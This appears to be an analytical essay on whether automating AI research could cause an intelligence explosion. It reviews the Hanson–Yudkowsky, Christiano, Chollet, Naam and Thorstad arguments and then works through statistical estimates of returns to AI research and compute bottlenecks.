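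But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess players use the Elo rating, in which the gap between two players predicts how they will score against each other. Every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. Chess programmers often estimate that doubling the computation adds 50 to 70 points, and less at the highest levels. At 60 points per doubling, the rating rises linearly with the number of doublings, while the odds grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.4 each time. A thousand times the computation, or about ten doublings, therefore adds only 600 points but multiplies the odds by about 32.

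A modest difference in rating can also make the outcome of a contest almost certain. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, gives a chess example in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, reached a peak rating of 2882, and the program Komodo was rated about 3358 in 2016. That gap implies an expected score of 94 per cent for Komodo against Carlsen. Ignoring draws, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time.

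Neither points nor odds measure how much more research a better system can do, which is the quantity that matters for self-improvement. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so Thorstad reasonably asks anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion to hardware to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But his own claim that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power also requires a unit of intelligence.

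Comparisons of computing power also leave out improvements in software. Yudkowsky noted that a modern chess program on a ten-year-old computer beats a ten-year-old program on a modern computer, even though the effort chess enthusiasts put into their programs was tiny compared with Intel's spending on chips.

Go shows how abrupt such progress can be. The first AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, learned from a large store of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero, which had a simpler design and used no human games, far surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky discussed the case in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but did not count it as the kind of self-improvement he had in mind. AlphaGo Zero gave itself ever stronger opponents, but people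 wrote its learning algorithm and it never changed it. The case is evidence that AI can gain ability suddenly, but it provides little evidence about a loop in which AI does AI research.

### Many firms or one mind

The 2008 blog debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, later published as a book, was largely about where improvement comes from. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose founders claim that its tools are so good at improving one another that the company will soon outgrow the rest of the economy. Investors would be right to dismiss this claim. The nearest real case he offered was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory built computer tools in the 1960s partly to make itself better at building tools. Engelbart's work influenced the whole industry, but his laboratory never pulled far ahead of it.

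Hanson's explanation was that every firm depends on thousands of tools that other firms make, so a firm that improves one of them gains more by selling the improvement and buying other firms' improvements than by keeping its own to itself. He expected AI projects to behave the same way, so the whole economy might speed up without any single project getting far ahead of the rest.

Hanson did expect economic growth to speed up. He counted perhaps four earlier jumps in growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From these he inferred that another jump would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to a month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than about whether one AI would do most of the improving.

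Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was extrapolating old trends into conditions where they would no longer hold. He borrowed the point from the economist Robert Lucas, who had criticised forecasts based on the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Once the central bank tried to exploit that trade-off, people changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Moore's law likewise describes what engineers with human brains achieved, so nobody should expect the same two-year rhythm from engineers who think a million times faster. Yudkowsky argued that a mind that could improve its own way of thinking would be a still larger change, since no number of chimpanzees can replace one human scientist.

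Hanson replied that theories about unfamiliar things are easy to invent, so it is safer to use ideas that have already worked on familiar ones. He had a point, since Yudkowsky's argument depended on curves of "difficulty" that nobody had measured. But four past jumps are very weak evidence for a forecast as precise as a doubling time of a week to a month. One could also choose other precedents. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from Moore's law, and another writer compared the idea with past beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true.

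Whether one project can pull ahead depends partly on how easily improvements spread. Yudkowsky observed that China was then growing faster than Australia because it could easily import what others had already discovered. Hominids pulled ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never spread to chimpanzees. An AI company is more like a country if its methods leak out through papers and departing staff, and more like a species if it keeps them to itself. Yudkowsky still expected a local takeoff, but he admitted that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing, and that this had moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view.

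### Mediocre self-improvers

Paul Christiano made a different case for continuity in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. People will use the mediocre one as soon as it is worth its cost, and it will speed up research a little. The next will speed it up a little more. By the time the excellent AI arrives, research will already be moving quickly, and that AI will be competing with the products of that research instead of with unaided humans.

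Christiano also had an answer to the gap between chimpanzees and people, which looks like a huge return on a small change to the brain. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so plenty of easy improvements in both remained. AI companies constantly select for useful abilities, so they are less likely to overlook a small change that would make their systems vastly more useful.

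Yudkowsky expected the mediocre stage of self-improvement to be narrow, with an AI either getting stuck without outside help or improving explosively fast. So far, the evidence on this point favors Christiano, because AI models that are mediocre self-improvers already help to write training code and no runaway has followed.

A gradual cause can still have a sudden effect. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942 by slowly pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. The outcome depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While k was below one, the number of neutrons rose with each pull and then levelled off. When k reached 1.0006, the number doubled every two minutes.

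That slow pace depended on the roughly 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If k had reached 1.0006 without them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the example to show that smooth progress towards a threshold can leave people little time after they cross it, but he did not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. Christiano's argument makes a jump that skips the mediocre stage unlikely, but the length of that stage depends on the strength of the feedback and the time each round takes.

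### Chollet and the self-improving civilisation

Some sceptics have more general objections. In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued among other things that intelligence is always specialised. He inferred this from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems.

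Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's reply with the example of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a simple rule puts the chance of another head at (M+1)/(M+N+2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two-thirds. This rule does well on coins with any bias and loses very little on a fair one. The theorem gives equal weight to a universe without patterns, where the rule would be useless, but an AI only has to work in ours. The answer seems to settle whether more general intelligence is possible, but it doesn't address how much effort finding it would take.

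Chollet's better argument was historical. He regards civilisation as a system that has long been improving itself. Such systems, he wrote in a passage quoted in the essay *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement" (a sigmoidal curve is S-shaped, rising steeply and then flattening). He explained why in a later interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. People can speed up a problem-solving process, he said, but improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

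*Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* replies that civilisation has already grown exponentially. World output has grown by a roughly steady percentage for decades, so the choice of scale affects this dispute as much as the one about chess. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives a more useful answer, which is that farming, science and computers all brought compounding gains, but people could never use those gains to make their brains larger or faster. By Chollet's own reasoning, the unimproved brain should then have become one of civilisation's bottlenecks. AI that does research would relieve that bottleneck, but experiments, factories and everything else that takes time would remain. We therefore cannot infer from the history of civilisation which limit would come next, or how soon.

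### Naam and the difficulty of designing minds

The technology writer Ramez Naam put the sceptics' argument in mathematical terms. In computational chemistry, the computation needed rises with the square of the problem's size, even with the fastest methods. If designing intelligence scales the same way, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

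The example doesn't quite work, since by the same rule the team could never have built an AI twice as intelligent as itself. Gwern pointed out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could also just copy itself and gain 100 per cent. Naam's follow-up post gave a more consistent version, which defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumed that a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, the next three generations reach about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and no later generation gets past 4.

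That ceiling appears because each generation starts from scratch with the same time and hardware. Gwern objected to the fixed budget, since a capable AI could obtain more computation. But even on fixed hardware, the ceiling disappears if each generation builds on the work of the last. Intelligence then grows by equal amounts forever, without accelerating. Difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, so each doubling of total effort brings only half a doubling of intelligence (r = 0.5).

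Naam is right that his assumptions rule out a runaway, but his conclusion depends on an exponent he took from chemistry. He would have got an r of about 5 from the history of chips, though neither figure comes from designing minds.

Gwern argued more broadly, as Muehlhauser did in reply to McDermott, that complexity theory puts few practical limits on AI. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the best possible. Two methods whose running times grow at the same rate with problem size can also differ enormously in actual speed.

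He added that diminishing returns have not made intelligence unimportant. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem eleven times as clever. Humans have about 113 times as many as a cat, and have remade the planet. This is a good reply to the view that a superhuman AI would hardly matter. But in making it he concedes that each added neuron probably brings less than the one before, and the comparison is no evidence that the next gain in intelligence would come sooner than the last. Gwern rejected the demand for this kind of "escape velocity", because an AI could stop improving and still be far more capable than people. That is true, but the AI's power would then not depend on an intelligence explosion.

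### Thorstad and the burden of proof

Thorstad makes a more careful claim than Chollet or Naam. He argues that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth it needs, but he does not say that an explosion is impossible. The version he attacks requires AI to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person, with growth accelerating for most of the way. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over the many rounds of improvement needed, and that one persistent bottleneck could stop the process.

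Thorstad uses world population to warn against extrapolating from a steep curve. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. More people did produce more people, but the growth rate still fell. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also criticises Chalmers for supporting the proportionality thesis with a single comparison. Chalmers observed that the difference between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that the comparison covers only one moment, at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many later rounds of improvement.

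That criticism is sound, and it would apply equally to an early burst of AI-led progress. Thorstad's case against growth is weaker where it relies on falling research productivity. He acknowledges that even models that predict an explosion include diminishing returns, and his figures for chips, drugs and crops do not show whether research productivity in AI would fall faster than research effort grows. His doubt that acceleration would last through many orders of magnitude is better supported, though a much shorter period of acceleration could still have large effects.

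The historical cases cannot settle the question, because the product did not do the research in any of them. Natural selection did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutation. Chip designers need software running on earlier chips to lay out billions of transistors, but people still decide what to build. A program that beats every human at chess cannot write a better chess program. At most, these cases show how much research each further improvement needed. An explosion also depends on how much additional research each improvement makes possible, which could not be measured until AI systems began to do research.

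## Statistical estimates of the returns to AI research

The returns to AI research, r, can be estimated from AI's own research record instead of from data on chips or crops. When progress is steady, research input grows just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, their efficiency doubles about 1.6 times. If research input doubles once over the same year, r is about 1.6.

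Both growth rates are hard to measure because companies do not publish how much research they do and nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Central estimates of r for software range from about 0.8 to 4, which includes the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, r = 1.

### Counting papers

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published estimates for several kinds of software, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises. Their data for chess were unusually good because ratings track the strength of programs over many years, while most fields of software have only a rough average rate of progress. They estimated an r of 0.83 for chess. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses their margin of error to calculate a range of 0.53 to 1.12, so chess research probably falls short of the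 threshold.

In March 2025 Eth and Davidson applied the same reasoning to AI. They compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research input had grown, and Tadepalli reports their range for r as 1 to 4. They based their argument that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI does the research on this range.

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting papers on computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. Paper counts account for differences in researchers' productivity, but they miss people who train models and publish nothing. For output, they had only one average growth rate per field, which is not enough to estimate both λ, the effect of extra research effort, and β, the rising difficulty of ideas. They therefore started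 with broad assumptions about both, under which steady exponential growth was the typical outcome, and updated them with the data.

The estimate of r for language models was 1.89, with a 90 per cent range of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it was 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. The central estimate for reinforcement learning was also above one, but lower than the one for language models. Forethought's median of 1.2 also comes from computer vision, so its agreement with the 1.26 estimate is weaker support than agreement between estimates from two separate fields would be.

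In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use these results to calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed it. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

How soon progress speeds up depends heavily on where r falls within that range. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months, as in the earlier examples, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 15 months when r is 1.9 and after about 40 months when r is 1.2. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as limited data combined with simplified models.

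### Counting staff and chips

Ho and Whitfill also tried a more direct measure, the researchers and computing power of a single company, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They expressed growth rates in natural logarithms, in which 0.69 a year means doubling. Staff grew at 0.85 a year (a factor of 2.3) and spending on compute at 1.3 (a factor of 3.7). They used 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency (a factor of about three).

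To add staff and compute together, they weighted each by its share of research spending. The justification is that a company that spends its money well keeps buying each input until another pound brings the same benefit wherever it goes. An input that takes two-thirds of the budget should then account for two-thirds of the effect of expanding everything. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts the compute share at 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, and including the shares they receive as pay, raises it to about 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill took the midpoint, 67 per cent, which gives:

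r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is half the paper-count estimate for language models, and it falls below the threshold of one. The choice of weights hardly affects it, since r is 0.99 at a compute share of 59 per cent and 0.93 at 75 per cent. Whether to count compute at all matters more. With staff as the only input, the same figures give 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. But that version attributes the contribution of extra chips to researchers, so it is a poor guide to a laboratory whose stock of chips has stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for fixed compute cuts all their estimates by two-thirds, which puts every central value below one.

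### How fast algorithms improve

The numerator is even less certain. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency by calculating how much the growth in training compute alone should have improved models, then attributing the rest of the improvement to algorithms. The estimate therefore includes anything else that improves models, such as cleaner data. For this reason, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, and it describes the existing estimates as incredibly uncertain.

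Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of the yearly gains from software improvements. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold gain per year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025 Whitfill and colleagues estimated a 3.5-fold gain per year for all software improvements, including those in later training, and in 2026 Ho put that broader figure at tenfold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress in pretraining, at 2.5-fold per year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones.

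The table shows what each estimate implies for r if research input triples every year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues assume.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, all software | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
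| Ho, all software | 10 times | 2.1 |

The estimates differ partly because some rows cover only pretraining and others cover all software. The broader figures are the relevant ones if AI researchers would also improve training after pretraining. But 3.5 and ten times a year are competing estimates of roughly the same quantity, and r is barely above one with the first and above two with the second.

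Gundlach and colleagues' two figures also suggest that r measured in the past may be too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. If new methods save more compute in large models than in small ones, part of the measured progress depended on training runs getting bigger, and such a laboratory could not count on repeating that part. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

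All of these figures concern training, but running AI researchers takes inference compute, so Tadepalli starts with inference efficiency. Among models that anyone can download, the inference compute needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year after allowing for better hardware. That estimate comes from few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of training efficiency and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

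### Errors in both directions

Language models have benefited a good deal from research that none of these measures of input include. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and came from computer vision. Companies also use research from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the growth rate of research input and so raise r. Epoch AI, however, warned in its summary of the 2024 estimates that ignoring progress made elsewhere can overstate the case for a runaway. The error can go in either direction, depending on whether the uncounted research grew more slowly or faster than the research in the data.

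Staff counts have a similar defect, because a company's employees include salespeople and lawyers. If their numbers have grown faster than the number of researchers, the calculation overstates growth in research and understates r. Leaving out AI's own work has the opposite effect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate for 2026 that counts only people and experimental compute would miss this growth and overstate r. Cunningham and colleagues leave inference out of their figure because they think it still takes a small share of research spending and because their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024.

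The division also assumes that efficiency has grown at a constant rate. If progress is speeding up, research input must be growing faster than needed to offset rising difficulty, and the ratio understates r. Suppose that efficiency and research input both triple in a year, λ is 0.6, and the growth rate of efficiency rises by a fifth each year. The ratio is then 1, but r is about 1.4.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability around the release in 2024 of the first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before they answer. But the tests lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much. The acceleration could also have come from one unusually good idea, in which case it is weak evidence about the returns to ordinary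 research.

A deeper problem is that the calculation treats a more intelligent researcher as equivalent to some number of less intelligent ones. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Nobody knows whether correcting this would raise or lower r. Ho and Whitfill suggest that smarter researchers may help research far more than additional researchers would, which would raise r. But if the output of research is intelligence instead of efficiency, that output has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r.

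Even if past returns to AI research were measured perfectly, using them to predict future returns would require a large extrapolation. Economists designed the growth model for economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill doubt that the model still holds when research input grows by several orders of magnitude in a few years, as it would if AI took over the work.

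### Separating skill from numbers

Tadepalli addresses part of the problem by separating two kinds of AI progress. Better AI can perform a larger share of research tasks, and it can do more work on those tasks with the same chips. If AI only does more work with the same chips, research stalls at the tasks that still need people. If it only performs a larger share of tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more of them and gains no additional researchers. Research therefore accelerates only if the return on each kind of progress is above one.

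To estimate the return to the amount of work, Tadepalli divides the growth in efficiency (0.92 in natural logarithms) by the growth in laboratory staff (0.86). The result, which is equivalent to r, is 1.07, almost exactly at the threshold, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

The share of tasks that AI can perform is harder to observe, so Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and an earlier study attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. In METR's test tasks, each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60 per cent of the remaining work. Tadepalli combines these figures, allows for how far abundant AI work can make up for scarce human work, and estimates a return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

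The return may be lower, because the 60 per cent figure comes from 96 test tasks, and real research may contain many more projects that take months. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30 per cent of the remaining work, and the return falls to about 1.4. If AI's work also could not make up at all for a shortage of human work, the return would fall to about 0.5.

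Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of them, though Tadepalli cautions against reading this share as the probability of an explosion. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates, and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. The simulations leave out any shortage of compute for training and experiments, which could only make acceleration harder.

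### Is the loop strong enough now?

An r near one is enough only if research effort rises in step with efficiency. While people still do much of the work it may not, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how strongly research effort responds to better AI today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than one:

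r × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. The last number is the gain in points when training compute rises by a factor of 2.7, or one unit in natural logarithms. They set it at 6.5, based on Epoch AI's data, and assume the same proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency would raise scores by as much. Research effort then has to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for each additional point.

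Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and an increase of 15 per cent per point compounds to roughly a doubling over that range. The requirement is therefore that research effort double whenever efficiency does.

Nobody has measured the actual response, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from Anthropic's models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers whom Anthropic surveyed in 2026 reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. A fourfold increase spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. That is well below 15 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not currently accelerating in a self-sustaining way.

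That conclusion depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and Cunningham and colleagues do not repeat the calculation with other inputs. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r rises to 2.1 and the required response falls to about 7 per cent, so a 9 per cent response would exceed it. The two would be equal if efficiency grew about sevenfold a year.

However, the tenfold figure fits poorly with the rest of the calibration. At 6.5 points for each unit of efficiency growth, tenfold progress would add 15 points a year with no increase in training compute. The two Claude models came out more than a year apart and differ by only 16 points, so the larger training runs would account for almost none of the difference. Assuming fewer points per unit of efficiency growth would remove the conflict but raise the required response again.

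Other evidence suggests that 9 per cent is too high. The fourfold uplift applies only to work that people do, but research also needs compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this but do not adjust the figure. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of training costs. If labour also makes up a third of research input, a fourfold uplift raises total research effort by a factor of only about 1.6. Over 16 points, that is about 3 per cent a point, below even the 7 per cent. Algorithms would have to become several hundred times as efficient every year for 3 per cent to be enough.

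Spending provides another check. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that imply one more ECI point is worth as much to a laboratory as 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. Multiplying that figure by inference's share of research spending gives the effect on research effort. For one point to raise research effort by 15 per cent, inference would have to take about half the research budget at the upper estimate and all of it at the lower one. No laboratory publishes its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is low compared with staff and experimental compute. The estimates date from 2023, before reasoning models, so they may no longer hold.

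The main reason to doubt the verdict is that 9 per cent is an average, while the condition depends on how much the next point would add. If the whole fourfold uplift had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 19 per cent, above the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is rising. They observe that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

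Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so at r = 1 Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive. A company could test this directly by assigning the two models to its researchers at random. Cunningham and colleagues list such a trial among the data they would most like to have.

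## Whether compute, data and waiting time limit the feedback

Better AI can greatly reduce the resources needed for thinking without reducing those needed for experiments. The simplest growth model leaves out this difference because it treats research input as a single quantity that doubles whenever algorithms become twice as efficient. Laboratories also need chips to test ideas, data to train on and time for training runs to finish. If these stay as scarce as before, AI that thinks as much as a million researchers may do far less than a million researchers' worth of research.

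### When thinking is cheap and experiments are not

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips for a hundred experiments a month, and AI then gives it the equivalent of a thousand researchers. With more time to study old results and discard weak ideas before testing them, the laboratory might learn as much from twenty well-chosen experiments as it used to learn from a hundred. Thinking and experiments would then be what economists call substitutes, meaning that more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. But if nobody can tell which ideas work without trying them, thinking and experiments are complements. The laboratory would have many more good proposals but still get only a hundred results a month.

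The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If researchers' pay rises by one per cent relative to the price of compute, and the laboratory responds by using two per cent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Inputs are substitutes if their elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what acceleration would require in each case if AI could do all the thinking and the stock of chips stayed fixed.

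| Elasticity of substitution | Effect of adding ever more AI researchers | What acceleration requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Research effort grows without limit, eventually in step with their number | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1, with compute at two-thirds of research spending | Research effort doubles each time their number rises eightfold | r above 3 |
| Below 1 | Research effort levels off | Ideas that get easier to find as algorithms improve |

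Whitfill and Wu think the requirement in the bottom row is fairly implausible, because if it held, a fixed staff of humans could produce an explosion without help from AI.

Ho and Whitfill assumed an elasticity of one when they corrected their estimates of r. Under that assumption, a one per cent increase in labour raises research effort by one per cent multiplied by labour's share of research spending. They put compute's share at two-thirds and labour's at a third, so doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26 per cent, and r falls to a third of its uncorrected value. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and the one based on OpenAI's staff and chips from 0.96 to 0.32.

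More recent accounts support the view that compute takes a high share of research spending. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic expected total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for research and training compute and $2.7 billion for running models for customers. Even if the remaining $2.9 billion all went to research staff, compute would make up 59 per cent of the research budget.

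If compute and thinking are complements, more AI thinking can speed up software progress only up to a ceiling. In an example from Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, with an elasticity of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up progress only about 30-fold. That would still fit a year of progress into twelve days, at least until ideas became harder to find. If thinking and compute start with equal weight, the same formula gives a ceiling of 32 at that elasticity, but only 2 at an elasticity of 0.5. Knowing that the two are complements therefore tells us little about the next few years unless we also know how strongly they complement each other.

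### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of four laboratories up to 2024. Their data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. There are fewer than thirty observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories moved their spending towards compute, as they should have if compute can replace thinking. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes compute and thinking strong substitutes.

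They then counted experiments instead of calculations, assuming that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the newest models. Suppose that chips deliver ten times as many calculations per dollar, but the newest model takes a hundred times as many calculations to train. An experiment on the scale of that model then costs ten times as much as before. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do when they cannot replace what they are buying. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would add nothing.

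Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results. The version based on calculations has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. The other version depends heavily on a guess that every laboratory, in every year, spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute. That ratio comes from one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real number changed.

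Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks left both results roughly unchanged. However, when they calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity in the version based on calculations fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but the elasticity went from above one to below one, so even the more optimistic version does not reliably show that the two inputs are substitutes.

A direct experiment would be more informative than further analysis of these accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, perhaps using AI instead of human labour to save money. A cheaper option would be to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

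### Cheaper and smaller experiments

Experiments already take most of the compute that laboratories use for research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90 per cent to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern in documents that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public. The compute outside final runs goes to tests at various scales, synthetic training data and models that the companies never release.

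A laboratory therefore has little compute to move into experiments. If OpenAI had cancelled all its final training runs in 2024, it could have run only about 11 per cent more experiments. Running more AI researchers would also take chips away from experiments. Laboratories still need to test a method even when they know it works elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can learn from larger rivals.

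Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms ease this shortage by also making experiments more efficient. If every doubling of efficiency halved the compute needed for a useful experiment, the same chips could run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Research effort would then double along with efficiency, and there would be no need to cut r to a third.

But a laboratory with better algorithms usually trains a better model with the same compute, instead of the same model with less. If experiments have to resemble the newest model, they use as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu note in a footnote that better algorithms do not change the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. In a case halfway between these views, each doubling of efficiency would let the laboratory run 41 per cent more useful experiments, and r would fall by a third instead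 of two-thirds. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models would then be 1.26, above the threshold.

Experiments could also be smaller. If a laboratory can predict how a method will work at full scale from tests a thousandth of that size, it can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. That would speed up research, but Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed gain of this kind does not change the condition for an explosion. The condition would change only if AI kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests.

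The history of near-frontier experiments also makes a complete stall less likely. Davidson observes that growing compute has not let laboratories run more of these experiments, because frontier models have grown too. If only these experiments mattered for progress, research effort would have been flat for years while algorithms kept improving at a fairly steady rate, so ideas could not have been getting much harder to find. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could then expect to continue at about its present pace, without an explosion or a stall. This assumes that past improvements in algorithms did not depend on larger training runs.

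### Algorithms that need large models

One widely used estimate is that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given level about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the source of that gain. They trained small models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same result. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but using all the components at once gave a gain of only 7.9-fold.

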